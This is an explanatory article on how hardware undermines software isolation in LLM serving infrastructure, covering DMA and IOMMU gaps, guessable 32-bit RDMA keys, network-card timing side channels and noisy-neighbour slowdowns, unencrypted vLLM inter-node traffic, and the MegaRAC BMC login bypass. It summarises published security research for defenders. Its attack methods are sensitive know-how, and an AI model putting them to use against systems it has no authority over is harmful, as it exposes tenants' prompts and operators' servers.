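# How hardware can bypass software protections when AI systems exchange data

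## How AI components exchange data and who guards each step

A service built on a large language model runs on many pieces of hardware. A server's processor receives the user's prompt, graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic, and network cards carry intermediate results to other servers. Data moves over a link at each step. Several customers often share the machines, and software keeps the customers apart. The operating system gives each program its own memory, a hypervisor divides one machine into several virtual ones, and encryption libraries scramble data sent over the network.

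All of this software depends on the hardware behaving as programmers expected, but the hardware sometimes does not. A network card can write to memory without involving the operating system. When two customers share a cache, the cache's speed changes with what either of them does. The software may contain no mistakes in such cases, and patching it may not help. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body for hardware-protected computing, states that a breach in a lower layer can defeat the security of any layer above it. Smith and Ingram's *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists hardware as a separate attack surface, alongside an AI system's models, data, software frameworks and run-time environment.

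### The path of a prompt

When a user types a question into a chat program, the user's device sends it to a server over an encrypted connection, normally with TLS, the protocol that secures web pages. TLS hides the text from everyone between the device and the server, and lets the device check which server it has reached. It doesn't hide the size and timing of the packets, and its protection ends where the server decrypts the question.

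The prompt is then plain text in the memory of an ordinary processor (CPU), which does a lot of work before any GPU starts. According to *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the CPU handles the web request, schedules it, splits the text into tokens (the numbered word pieces that a model reads) and starts each round of work on the GPUs. A serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang manages these jobs. According to *Delta Tokenizer* (2026), the engine first joins the conversation into one long string, with markers for who wrote what, then tokenizes it. Mainstream engines repeat this at every turn, according to Chung and colleagues, so the whole conversation returns to the CPU's memory each time the user adds a line.

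Page tables are the main guard here. They translate a program's memory addresses into physical ones, and the processor consults them on every access, so a program cannot address memory that belongs to another program. Containers give each group of programs its own view of files and the network on top of a shared operating system, and a hypervisor adds another layer of address translation for each virtual machine. On a shared server, a customer typically rents a fixed share of the hardware, such as four GPUs and eight CPU cores in an example from Chung and colleagues. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual layout of an Intel processor, in which each core has two caches to itself and all cores share a third, so customers with separate cores may still share that third cache.

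The tokens travel from the server's memory to a GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices. The GPU driver sets up the transfer. The GPU can then fetch the data by direct memory access (DMA), without the processor copying it, and a hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which addresses the GPU can reach. The model's weights cross the same link when the service starts. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the weights, for training clusters, as the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. By that formula, a model with eight billion parameters at two bytes each has 16 GB of weights. The link stays in use afterwards because the CPU has to intervene at least once for every token of the reply.

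On the GPU the prompt grows enormously. In a phase called prefill, the model processes all of the prompt's tokens and stores two sets of vectors for each, the keys and values, so that it need not compute them again. This store is the KV cache. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives its size in bytes as

M = 2 · L · ℓ · d · (h_kv / h) · b

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the number of tokens, d the width of the model's internal vectors, h_kv / h the ratio of key-value heads to attention heads, and b the bytes per number. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096, a ratio of 8 to 32 and two bytes per number. That comes to 128 KB for each token and about 4 GB for a prompt of 32,000 tokens. By the common rule of thumb of four characters to a token, the same prompt as text would fill some 130 KB. An operator who thinks of "the prompt" as a short text therefore has about thirty thousand times as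 much derived data to guard, and most of it never passes through the software that handled the text.

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so operators commonly split each layer across several. The GPUs must then combine their partial results before any can continue. On Nvidia's larger machines, this traffic runs over NVLink, which moves 900 GB per second on the H100 servers that Chung and colleagues tested. Their servers without NVLink used PCIe at 64 GB per second. The driver and a communication library determine which GPUs exchange data. Avesani and colleagues calculate the size of each exchange by multiplying the number of tokens by the vector width and the bytes per number. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 270 MB when the model reads a 32,000-token prompt and 8 KB when it writes a single token.

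Some services use different servers for reading the prompt and for writing the reply. *A CXL Memory Rack for Multi-Turn LLM Serving* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how the KV cache moves between them. The engine cuts the cache into blocks of 128 tokens, 16 MB each for Llama-3.1-8B, and a transfer library can move them with RDMA, in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. In the paper's own design for a shared memory store, a directory server gives the worker a machine number and a memory address, and the worker reads from that address directly. The far machine's page tables still exist, but its operating system is not involved in the individual read, so limits on access have to come from the network cards and from whoever configured them.

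The data remains after the reply is sent. Engines keep KV caches for the next turn and, when GPU memory runs short, move them to the server's main memory, then to a local disk, then to storage shared by many servers. Chung and colleagues report that in long agent sessions, over 95% of each turn's input comes from such a cache. An attacker who missed the prompt on its way in may later find traces of it in any of these places.

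The model generates its reply one token at a time. The GPU computes scores for the possible next tokens, and the CPU picks one, checks whether the reply has ended and, if not, launches the next step. A service that streams its answers encrypts and sends each piece of text immediately, so the pace of the packets roughly matches the pace of the computation.

### Terms for what can go wrong

A trust boundary separates the parts a system must rely on from the parts it treats as possibly hostile. On a conventional server, the operating system and the hypervisor are on the trusted side. The Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes the older view, in which attackers were programs running on the machine and a limited set of outsiders who came in through the network or ports such as USB.

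A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area. By the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition, outsiders cannot view or change the data inside it, or change the code. A confidential virtual machine is a virtual machine that runs inside a TEE, shielded from its host. Attestation lets a remote user check that a TEE is real. The hardware signs a statement of which device and software are running, and the user's side checks the signature before sending any secrets. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, judges that confidential computing is not enough by itself to secure an entire system.

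A side channel can reveal a secret even when a trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps every byte of data hidden. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, covers inference from a program's running time or memory use and from physical effects such as power draw and electromagnetic emissions. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives an example from cryptography, in which a program multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number, one bit at a time. For a 0 it performs a doubling, and for a 1 it performs a doubling and an addition. Someone who records the chip's power use can read the secret from the power trace, and someone who can only time the program learns how many of the bits are 1. The programmer can fix this simply by adding a dummy addition after each 0, but has to know that the problem exists.

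In a covert channel, two programs that are not allowed to communicate deliberately use the same kinds of effect to signal through something they share, for instance by keeping a cache busy or leaving it idle. In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the hardware so that it computes or stores a wrong value. Kocher and colleagues cite attacks that did this with ordinary software, by altering the contents of physical memory.

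### Four places to stand

An attacker's access to the system determines what they can do with such effects. *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a review draft from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists adversaries for confidential computing in the cloud. One is another tenant, a customer on the same physical machine who has no special rights but can run programs next to the victim's and time them. MITRE concedes that new leaks of this sort are a residual risk wherever customers share chips.

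The machine's operator is a far stronger attacker. MITRE considers a malicious insider at the cloud provider, or an intruder with the same rights, and assumes this attacker fully controls the hypervisor, host operating system, network and disks. The attacker can therefore read all memory outside a TEE and tamper with data passing between a virtual machine and its devices.

Someone with physical access can attach a probe to the wires of the memory bus or plug a device into a free slot. Published threat models differ on whether they cover this attacker. MITRE puts physical attacks out of scope and leaves them to the provider's own security. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes simpler attacks, such as bus monitoring and rogue PCIe devices, but excludes long, invasive work on the chip itself. MITRE's choice is hard to reconcile with the rest of its model, because an insider at the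 provider may well have access to the server room. A customer buying confidential computing for protection from the provider should check which of the two views the product follows.

The network observer, someone at an internet provider or on the same wireless network, holds the weakest position but can still record the sizes and times of encrypted packets. Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, classifies attackers by what they can measure, and those who measure only a program's total running time can sometimes do so remotely. Attackers who probe the state of a cache need to share hardware with the victim.

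### Why the software does not notice

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) sets out the underlying problem. A customer gives confidential data to a service program and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Files and messages are easy to block, but the service could also encode data in the bill it sends. It could open and close a file in a pattern that another program detects by trying to open the same file. Or it could vary how heavily it uses the machine while another program measures the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel because it was never meant to carry information. The channel is noisy, but suitable coding gets the message through as long as the effect on speed is not zero.

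He proposed that the operating system enforce a pattern of resource use that the customer had set in advance, even if this meant slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. He expected this to add a lot of overhead and also offered a less demanding option, which was to accept some leakage but limit its rate. These are still the main options.

Modern serving engines have a lot of the coupling that Lampson worried about. Chung and colleagues sent a test request to a model that was busy with other people's long prompts. With few CPU cores, the first token took between 1.47 and 7.11 times as long to arrive as with plenty of cores, and in some set-ups the request timed out. They were studying performance and did not try to extract information, but a delay that depends on other users' requests could be the basis for a side channel.

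Software has trouble detecting these effects because it controls hardware through an instruction set, such as x86 or Arm's. The instruction set specifies what each instruction does to registers and memory, but not how long it takes, how much power it draws or what it leaves behind in caches. This freedom lets chip designers build faster processors that run old programs unchanged.

Reineke shows the consequences with a few tiny programs. One waits one second if a secret bit is set and a hundred seconds if it is not. It leaks on any sensible machine, so hardware alone cannot solve the problem. Another multiplies an input by a secret. On processors that take a shortcut when a factor is zero, the running time leaks information, while on others the same program is safe. A third reads memory at a secret address and then at an address the attacker picks. Without a cache, it may always take the same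 time. With one, the second read is fast if both addresses lie in the same block, and the attacker can work out most of the secret address by trying different inputs. Programmers cannot learn from the instruction set manual which of these machines they have, and vendors do not publish enough about their chips' internals for them to find out.

Spectre made this a problem for practically everyone in 2018. When a value is slow to arrive from memory, a fast processor predicts which way the program will branch and carries on, discarding the work if the prediction was wrong. Designers had assumed that discarded work was harmless because the registers returned to their earlier state, but the caches did not. Kocher and colleagues induced a program to read its own secrets during work that would be discarded, then recovered the secrets from the state of the cache. In one test they read the entire memory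 of a victim program they had written for the purpose, and in another, JavaScript code read data from the browser process that ran it. They confirmed the flaw on Intel and AMD processors and on Arm-based phone chips. Separation between processes and between containers had relied on discarded work being harmless. In their abstract, they called for instruction sets to specify what a processor may and may not leak.

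A hardware-software contract is an attempt to specify what information a chip can leak. The formal version for speculation dates to *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020), which Reineke wrote with three colleagues. His later tutorial explains the idea with a toy processor that takes 32 cycles to divide, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract for this chip could state that every division leaks its divisor. That would be correct but broader than necessary, and a tighter contract would state that division leaks only whether the divisor is 0 or 1.

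Running a program under a contract yields a list of everything the contract concedes along the way. Write C(s) for that list when the program starts from state s, and A(s) for what an attacker can observe on the real chip. The chip satisfies the contract if, for any two starting states s and s′ with caches and predictors in the same condition,

C(s) = C(s′) implies A(s) = A(s′).

The programmer is responsible for ensuring that C(s) = C(s′) whenever s and s′ differ only in secret data. If the programmer and the hardware both meet their obligations, the attacker sees the same thing whatever the secret is, and the programmer does not need to study the chip. Cryptographers had long followed an unwritten contract of this type, under which code must not branch on secrets, use them as addresses, or pass them to instructions whose running time varies. Spectre showed that real processors violated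 this contract.

Progress since then has been limited. Arm and Intel now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they handle, but software has to switch the mode on, and the guarantee does not cover timing differences caused by speculation. Researchers have proved contracts for small open-source processors, but their methods do not yet scale to commercial chips, whose designs are secret anyway. Researchers can only test those chips, and they have found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Reineke also discusses only CPUs, while the prompt spends most of its time on GPUs and the links between them. For those, a programmer still has to rely on the assumptions in the right-hand column below.

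| Hop | Software guard | Hardware assumption |
|---|---|---|
| User's device to server, and back | Transport encryption (TLS) | Both ends keep their keys secret; packet sizes and timing reveal nothing important |
| Server processor and memory | Page tables, containers, hypervisor | Memory keeps the values written to it; shared caches and speculation leave no readable trace |
| Processor to GPU over PCIe | GPU driver, IOMMU settings | The device is genuine and stays within its limits; nobody taps the link |
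| Inside the GPU | Driver and the GPU's own page tables | GPU memory keeps its bits; shared units do not expose one tenant's work to another |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Driver, communication library | One tenant's traffic does not measurably change another's timing |
| Server to server | Serving software, network isolation | Network cards enforce access limits without the operating system's help |

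## Devices that read and write memory without the operating system

The page tables that isolate programs from each other apply only to the processor's own memory accesses. GPUs and network cards use direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses those tables.

### How a device reaches memory

The driver, the part of the operating system that controls the device, starts a transfer by setting aside a buffer in main memory and pinning it so that the operating system won't move it. It then writes a description of the transfer, with the buffer's address, the length and the direction, and signals the device. The device reads the description and sends a series of read or write requests over PCIe, each containing a memory address. After the last request, the device notifies the processor, which has been free to do other work during the transfer.

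In the simplest arrangement, a device reads and writes memory using physical addresses that nothing checks. A faulty or malicious device can then read any program's memory or overwrite the operating system.

The IOMMU sits between the PCIe link and main memory and checks each device's requests against a table of addresses that device may use. Every request carries a number that identifies the device, and the IOMMU uses this number to find the right table. It then looks up the address, checks whether the device may read or write there, and replaces the address with the physical one. If no entry in the table permits the request, the IOMMU blocks it and reports a fault.

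The IOMMU's protection depends on how carefully the operating system fills in its tables. Each entry covers at least a whole page, usually 4 KB, so a driver that shares a 200-byte message also exposes whatever else is on that page. Removing entries is slow, so some systems remove them in batches, and a device can briefly reach a buffer after the driver has reused it. The IOMMU also doesn't examine the data. In the GPUBreach attack, a GPU wrote only where the IOMMU allowed, but the driver relied on the contents of that memory.

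The IOMMU's lookup takes time, so an optional PCIe feature called address translation services (ATS) lets a device request translations in advance and keep them in its own cache. The device's later requests carry the physical address and are marked as already translated, and the IOMMU normally lets them through without repeating the lookup. When the operating system withdraws a page, it sends the device an invalidation message, and the device has to delete the cached translation and confirm that it has done so.

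With ATS, security depends on the device marking addresses as translated only if they came from the IOMMU, and deleting old translations when told to. A card with altered firmware could put any physical address in a request and mark it as translated. Linux leaves ATS off for devices it classes as untrusted, such as those on external ports, but the GPUs and network cards in a data centre are usually internal. An operator who turns on ATS for them is trusting them to follow these rules.

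### One write to another machine

RDMA extends DMA across a network, and its attraction is speed. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026) connected two servers with 40 Gbit/s cards and measured a delay of 0.74 microseconds with RDMA, against 8.95 with TCP, the usual internet protocol. RDMA also raised the data rate from 21.6 to 37.2 Gbit/s. It now accounts for up to 70% of cloud network traffic, according to a figure cited in *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2026).

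Suppose that one server has read a prompt and needs to send a block of the KV cache to the server that will write the reply. Tsai, Payer and Zhang (2019), in *Pythia*, describe how the two sides set up such a transfer:

1. The receiving program allocates a buffer and registers it with its network card as a memory region. The card stores the address range and assigns two keys to it, one for local use and one for remote use. The remote key is the rkey, a 32-bit number.
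2. The receiving program sends the buffer's address and the rkey to the other server. The two sides also open a connection, which in RDMA consists of a pair of queues.
3. The sending program puts a write request in its queue without calling the kernel, the core of the operating system. Slides from Netdev, a Linux networking conference, show what follows: the card fetches the request, locates the data in registered memory and moves it out by DMA.
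4. The request crosses the network with a connection number, a sequence number, the target address, the rkey, the data length and two checksums.
5. The receiving card checks the request, translates the address and writes the data to memory by DMA. The receiving server's processor takes no part in this.

Slides on RDMA's weaknesses from the OpenFabrics Alliance, an industry group for fast networking, show how the network card checks an arriving packet. The card verifies the checksums, matches the packet to a connection and compares the sequence number with the one it expects. It then checks that the rkey belongs to a registered region, that the address lies inside that region and that the region allows remote writes. The slides have the words "No security here" where a check of the client's identity would belong. The checksums catch transmission errors, but they don't depend on a secret, so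 anyone can compute a correct one for a forged packet.

With GPUDirect RDMA, the registered buffer is in GPU memory. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) outlines, but does not implement, the steps for loading data from a storage server this way. The application registers a GPU buffer and obtains its keys through an Nvidia kernel module. It passes the address, size and rkey to the storage server, which writes directly into the GPU's memory. The data never enters the receiving server's main memory, so software there cannot inspect it on the way. If the network card and the GPU share a PCIe switch, the traffic may also bypass the IOMMU unless the operator configures the switch to route it through the IOMMU, which is slower.

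The kernel still helps to register memory and open connections. Once the data flows, it no longer does several things that administrators take for granted:

- **Filtering.** Ordinary packets pass through the kernel's firewall rules, but one-sided RDMA reads and writes go from the card to memory.
- **Encryption.** On an ordinary connection, the kernel or a library can encrypt data before it leaves. An RDMA card sends the bytes as they are in memory, unless the program has encrypted them or the card does so itself.
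- **Logging.** A one-sided read leaves no record in the server's software. Hardware counters show the amount of traffic, but Tsai and colleagues found it hard to attribute that traffic to particular accesses.
- **Rate limits.** Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Noisy Neighbor*, point out that neither the operating system nor the software that runs containers can see these flows or slow them down.

According to *NeVerMore* (2022), any user without special rights can inject packets into RDMA connections that other users of the same machine have opened on the same network controller. The OpenFabrics Alliance slides suggest that this is possible because an ordinary user can create a connection and manually set its route, destination and sequence numbers, and because the packet header has no field for the connection that sent it. The receiving card therefore has little to distinguish a forged packet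 from a real one.

### How much protection a 32-bit key gives

Zhu and colleagues warn that anyone with a valid rkey and the matching address can read or write the memory without further authentication. This was reasonable in the trusted computing clusters that RDMA's designers had in mind, but in a public cloud the rkey has to work as a password.

A 32-bit key has about 4.3 billion possible values. Fast network cards can handle millions of small requests per second. At one million guesses per second, an attacker would try every value in 72 minutes and find a particular key after 36 minutes on average.

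Wrong guesses therefore need to have consequences. On RDMA's reliable connections, a wrong key normally breaks the connection, and the client has to open a new one. If that takes 10 milliseconds, the average search grows from 36 minutes to about 249 days, but an attacker with a thousand parallel connections would need only six hours. The server also has to count failed attempts and block the client responsible. The kernel would usually do this, but it doesn't detect these attempts.

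This assumes that the card picks keys at random. If it assigns them in a regular sequence, an attacker can register some memory of their own and try values near the key they receive. A victim's key within a thousand values of the attacker's would take at most ten seconds to find, even at 10 milliseconds per guess. Someone who can read the network traffic doesn't need to guess, because the request carries the rkey unencrypted.

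Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) showed in *ReDMArk* that these problems could be exploited in practice. They impersonated clients to inject packets, accessed memory without permission and caused denial of service. Kim and colleagues, summarizing the work, add that weak authentication let an attacker infer access keys and take over connections. Taranov (2021) counts ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks and eight proposed mitigations. The tests are five years old and newer cards may assign keys differently, but the key is still 32 bits long. An operator should check how a card generates its keys before relying on them.

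### What a shared card gives away

Keys don't help against an attacker who has legitimate access and measures how long the card takes to respond. Tsai and colleagues found a timing side channel of this kind in 2019. To work without the processor, an RDMA card needs its own information about connections, memory regions and page tables. It keeps this in a small, fast memory on the card and moves some entries to the server's main memory when that fills up. A request that needs one of those entries must wait while the card fetches it over PCIe.

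In their set-up, a server offered data to several clients over RDMA. The attacker and the victim were ordinary clients on separate machines. The attacker made enough requests to push the entry for a chosen page out of the card's memory, waited, and then read that page. A quick response meant that the victim had read the page in the meantime, which brought the entry back. One round took as little as 57 microseconds and was right 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers tested four types of card, in their laboratory and in a public cloud, and also attacked Crail, a real data store that uses RDMA.

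This attack reveals which 4 KB page the victim read but not its contents, and the attacker needs permission to read the same page. Such permission is common in shared data stores, which exist to give many clients access to the same data. A shared store of KV caches has a similar layout. If customers can reuse each other's cached text, one might be able to tell when another's prompt starts with a particular passage. Tsai and colleagues didn't test this, and a store that keeps each customer's cache separate would prevent it.

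Sharing a card also allows one customer to slow down another. Kim and colleagues studied this on Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. They used a standard feature called SR-IOV to divide the card into virtual cards, one for each container, but the containers still shared the same caches and processing units. The attacker followed the RDMA protocol throughout and needed no stolen key, only a second container on the victim's machine to exchange traffic with.

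When the attacker flooded the card with work, the victim's bandwidth fell from 26.61 to 1.64 Gbit/s, a loss Kim and colleagues report as 93.9%. The attacker's traffic stayed below 5 Gbit/s, so an administrator looking for a customer using up the link would not have found one. In a test with three victims, each lost over 90% of its bandwidth. Another attack forced the card to keep replacing its stored address translations. Over 40 seconds, the victim's average delay rose from 1.56 to 1,746 microseconds, which the paper reports as an increase of about 1,117 times, and the cache miss rate rose from 14.48% to 31.07%.

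Limiting the attacker's bandwidth did not stop the attack in a test by Kim and colleagues. They capped one container at 4 Gbit/s and repeated the flood, and the other containers still lost 73.4% of their performance. The attack works by using up space in caches and time in processing units, and the cap limits only bytes. Kim and colleagues propose monitoring each container's use of these resources and slowing down the heaviest users, but have not yet built this.

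Their experiments used two small servers without GPUs, so the losses in a large AI cluster could be different. They also measured only lost performance, not leaked data. But the BlueField-3 containers competed for the same kind of on-card cache that Tsai and colleagues had exploited six years earlier on older cards, so virtual cards may not have closed the side channel.

### Encryption between servers is usually off

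TLS normally protects the connection between a user and an AI service, but traffic inside the service may lack similar protection. According to the *Security* page for vLLM, a widely used serving engine, "All communications between nodes in a multi-node vLLM deployment are insecure by default". This includes transfers of the KV cache and the partial results that GPUs exchange when they share a model.

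Some of this traffic runs through PyTorch, the software library underneath vLLM. The vLLM page's summary of PyTorch's security guide states that "Messages are sent unencrypted". PyTorch's distributed features also have no authorization protocol, for performance reasons, and accept connections from anywhere. PyTorch's developers intended these features for internal networks only, so an operator who exposes them to other tenants is using them in a way they weren't designed for.

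vLLM's remedy is to put the servers on an isolated network, with firewalls that open only the necessary ports. This avoids the cost of encrypting every packet, though the operator may have to pay for separate equipment and give up some sharing. It also places every machine on that network inside the trust boundary. One compromised server could read or forge the others' traffic.

A single default setting can break isolation. *CVE-2025-47277*, an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4. Operators could specify a private network address for transferring KV caches, and the developers intended the interface to be reachable only at that address, but PyTorch's connection service listened on all of the machine's network interfaces by default. The flaw affected only one type of cache transfer, but an operator who had followed the instructions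 could have exposed the service to another network.

### Repairs and their costs

To limit the damage from a leaked or guessed rkey, Zhu and colleagues recommend registering only the memory a transfer needs, giving each tenant separate connections and protection domains (groups of memory regions and connections that work only with each other), and issuing keys that expire quickly. An attacker with a stolen key could then reach one buffer for a short time, not the whole KV cache.

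Each region takes up space in the card's small memory, and programs that use smaller regions have to register and withdraw them more often. Tsai and colleagues report that most RDMA applications use large regions for performance reasons. In *Patronus*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2023) write that existing remote-memory systems did without memory protection because fine-grained permissions were commonly believed to be impractical. Their system aims to combine protection with high performance.

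An operator can also take control of RDMA away from tenants. Zhu and colleagues moved the client software for a storage system from the server's main processor to a BlueField-3 card, where the operator could enforce rules on keys and connections. RDMA performance on the card was comparable to that on the main processor, but ordinary TCP traffic was much slower, so the approach suits RDMA better than a mixture of the two. They measured the system's speed but did not test it against attacks.

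Programmable switches can check traffic as it passes. Xing, Hsu and colleagues (2022) used them in *Bedrock* to put source authentication, access control and logging into the network. They report that data transfers kept RDMA's native speed, with no changes to the network cards, operating systems or RDMA libraries. These checks restore several protections lost when RDMA bypasses the kernel, but they don't hide the packets' contents.

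Encrypting in a switch has proved much harder. Bångsbo and colleagues implemented AES, the standard cipher, on an Intel Tofino switch that had no encryption hardware. AES works on 16-byte blocks, and each block needed ten passes through the switch, so a 128-byte payload needed 80. The best rate was 1.9 Gbit/s, about a twentieth of the unencrypted rate on the same equipment. With 256-byte payloads, the switch lost 18% of packets even at a very low load.

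The protection was also weak. The switch encrypted data in ECB mode, which turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so repeated patterns remain visible. The design had no defence against altered or replayed packets, and data travelled unencrypted from the sending server to the switch. Bångsbo and colleagues call the results viable for production, which is hard to accept given these gaps and the size of AI workloads. Intel has also been phasing out Tofino since 2025.

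Encryption on the network card is more promising because the card can encrypt data before it leaves the server. Google released PSP, a protocol for this, in 2022. PSP gives each connection its own key. The receiving card can compute that key from a master key and a number in the packet, so it doesn't have to store a key for every connection.

RoCE BALBOA is an open design for an RDMA card, built on a reprogrammable chip. In the 2025 preprint, Heer and colleagues added AES encryption and still filled a 100 Gbit/s link. The encryption stage took ten clock cycles, which is 40 nanoseconds at the design's 250 MHz (the preprint gives 25 nanoseconds), and used 5% of the chip's logic cells. A 16-core server processor encrypted about 3,600 MB per second, or 29 Gbit/s, on very large transfers. Part of that gap came from how the processor waited for new data, so software with a better trigger might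 narrow it somewhat.

The KV cache for the 32,000-token prompt in the Llama-3.1-8B example takes up about 4.2 GB. At the measured rates, moving it once would take:

| Set-up | Measured rate | Time for 4.2 GB |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption, 40 Gbit/s card (Bångsbo and colleagues) | 37.2 Gbit/s | 0.9 s |
| Encryption in the switch (Bångsbo and colleagues) | 1.9 Gbit/s | 17.7 s |
| Encryption on 16 processor cores, 100 Gbit/s link (Heer and colleagues) | 29 Gbit/s | 1.2 s |
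| Encryption on the card, 100 Gbit/s link (Heer and colleagues) | about 100 Gbit/s | 0.3 s |

A user would notice a 17.7-second wait for the first word of a reply, but probably not the delay from encryption on the card. But commercial cards may not match this prototype. Heer and colleagues cite evidence that the encryption units on BlueField cards can't keep up with full network speed.

The preprint used ECB, which left the same visible patterns as on the switch. The version that Heer and colleagues presented at the OSDI conference in July 2026 uses counter mode, which hides repeated blocks as long as the card never reuses a counter value with the same key. Counter mode alone doesn't detect tampering. Someone who flips a bit in the encrypted data flips the same bit in the decrypted data, so a secure link also needs an authentication code for each packet.

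Encryption on the card would stop a network eavesdropper from reading rkeys and prompts. It wouldn't stop the attacks by Tsai and by Kim, in which the attackers were legitimate clients with working connections. The card would also hold the encryption keys and see the data before encrypting it, so an attacker who controlled its firmware could read everything that passed through.

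## Management chips, firmware and hidden circuits below the operating system

A network card is one of several small computers in a server that run their own software. The one with the widest reach is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a chip on the motherboard that lets administrators control the server remotely. The security company Greenbone notes that this works even when the server is off or has stopped responding.

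### What a management controller can reach

Walking to the rack each time a server hangs is impractical in a data centre with ten thousand of them, so administrators connect to the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) over the network. They can then switch the power off and on, watch the screen, type on a virtual keyboard or install new firmware (the built-in software that a device runs from the moment it starts). According to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, AI data centres also depend on BMCs to monitor the temperature and power draw of GPUs.

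The BMC has its own processor and memory, and usually runs a version of Linux. It connects to the network through its own port or by sharing the server's network card. It appears to the server as a graphics card, a keyboard and a disk drive, connected over PCIe and USB. A slower bus carries commands between the BMC and the server's operating system, and anyone who controls that operating system can usually send the BMC commands without a password. Small control buses connect the BMC to the fans, sensors and power supplies. On many boards, the BMC can also rewrite the chip that holds the server's startup firmware.

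The operating system can't supervise any of this because the BMC's code runs on a different processor. The BMC starts before the operating system and keeps its code in its own storage, and the server's page tables and hypervisors have no effect on it. An antivirus program on the server can examine only what the BMC presents to it. Eclypsium's claim that network monitoring also can't detect a compromised BMC seems too strong, since an attacker's commands still have to cross a network that the operator can watch.

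An attacker who controls the baseboard management controller (BMC) can reach prompts and model weights indirectly, even though these don't normally pass through it. The attacker could restart the server from a virtual disk, run their own operating system and copy any unencrypted data on the drives, including weights and any KV caches the inference engine had moved there. A restart interrupts the service, so the operator may notice. Altered startup firmware is harder to spot once it is in place.

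### The MegaRAC flaw

Many server makers buy their BMC software, MegaRAC, from AMI, an American firmware company, and adapt it. In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC (CVE-2024-54085) that let an attacker take over a BMC without a password.

The flaw was in MegaRAC's version of Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. Redfish requests can come from an administrator on the network, who has to log in, or from the server's own operating system over an internal connection, where MegaRAC could accept them without a login. MegaRAC told the two apart by comparing a network address in the request with the address of the internal connection, but the sender could set the address in the request. An attacker who entered the internal address could skip the login and create an administrator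 account.

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on the Cray XD670, a server that HPE builds for eight Nvidia GPUs. The researchers tested two firmware versions on a physical machine and the latest version in an emulator. They also found the flaw in an Asus server's firmware and, by reading the code, in a device from ASRock Rack. An internet search found about 1,000 exposed management interfaces, but Eclypsium didn't establish how many were vulnerable.

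An attacker with an administrator account could install malware, replace firmware or keep the server restarting in a loop that its owner could not stop. Eclypsium also lists physical damage from excessive voltage, but doesn't report having tried it. The attacker could also use one BMC to send commands to others on the same management network. On the usual ten-point severity scale, Eclypsium scored the flaw 10.0 for interfaces open to the internet and 9.6 for those reachable only from a neighbouring network.

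In March, Eclypsium knew of no attacks using the flaw. On 25 June 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, "based on evidence of active exploitation". It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. CISA did not publish details of the attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether any hit GPU servers. Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the vendor's fix or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

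AMI sent patches for the flaw to the server makers, each maker had to build them into its own firmware, and operators then had to take servers out of service to install the result. Eclypsium estimates that AMI's customers include more than a dozen affected manufacturers. It recommends keeping management interfaces off the internet and behind a firewall, and checking logs for new accounts. These steps require little effort, and most large operators probably follow them already, but they don't stop an attacker who controls the server's operating system from using the flaw through the internal connection.

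Bare-metal clouds, which rent out whole servers without a hypervisor, put every customer in that position. Eclypsium demonstrated the danger in 2019 by placing altered BMC firmware on such a server, where it would have remained when the next customer rented it. In 2023, Nvidia's security researchers presented 18 flaws in BMC software at a hacker conference.

### What a signature on firmware proves

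The standard defence against altered firmware is secure boot. The manufacturer signs a fingerprint of the firmware image with a private key. The matching public key, or a fingerprint of it, sits in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. When the chip powers on, a small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the next one, and so on until the whole system is running. Servers can apply this to the BMC and the startup firmware, and Nvidia's GPUs contain security processors that do the same for GPU firmware.

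Secure boot would stop an attacker from installing their own firmware if the permanent program and the signing key are sound. It would not have prevented the MegaRAC attack. The flawed code came from the manufacturer, so it would have carried a valid signature, which proves only who released the firmware and that nobody has changed it since. MegaRAC had a similar login flaw in 2023. AMI's patch fixed that one, and Eclypsium could not determine whether the new flaw came from an incomplete repair or from a change elsewhere. Signing also doesn't keep the code secret. Eclypsium notes that the MegaRAC images are unencrypted, so anyone who finds the flaw in them can write an exploit without much difficulty.

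Old versions are another problem. Suppose that version 17 of some firmware has a flaw and version 18 repairs it. The signature on version 17 remains valid, so an attacker who is able to install updates can put version 17 back and use the old flaw. To prevent this, a chip can store a minimum version number m in fuses that it can raise but never lower. It then runs an image with version number v only if the signature is valid and

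v ≥ m.

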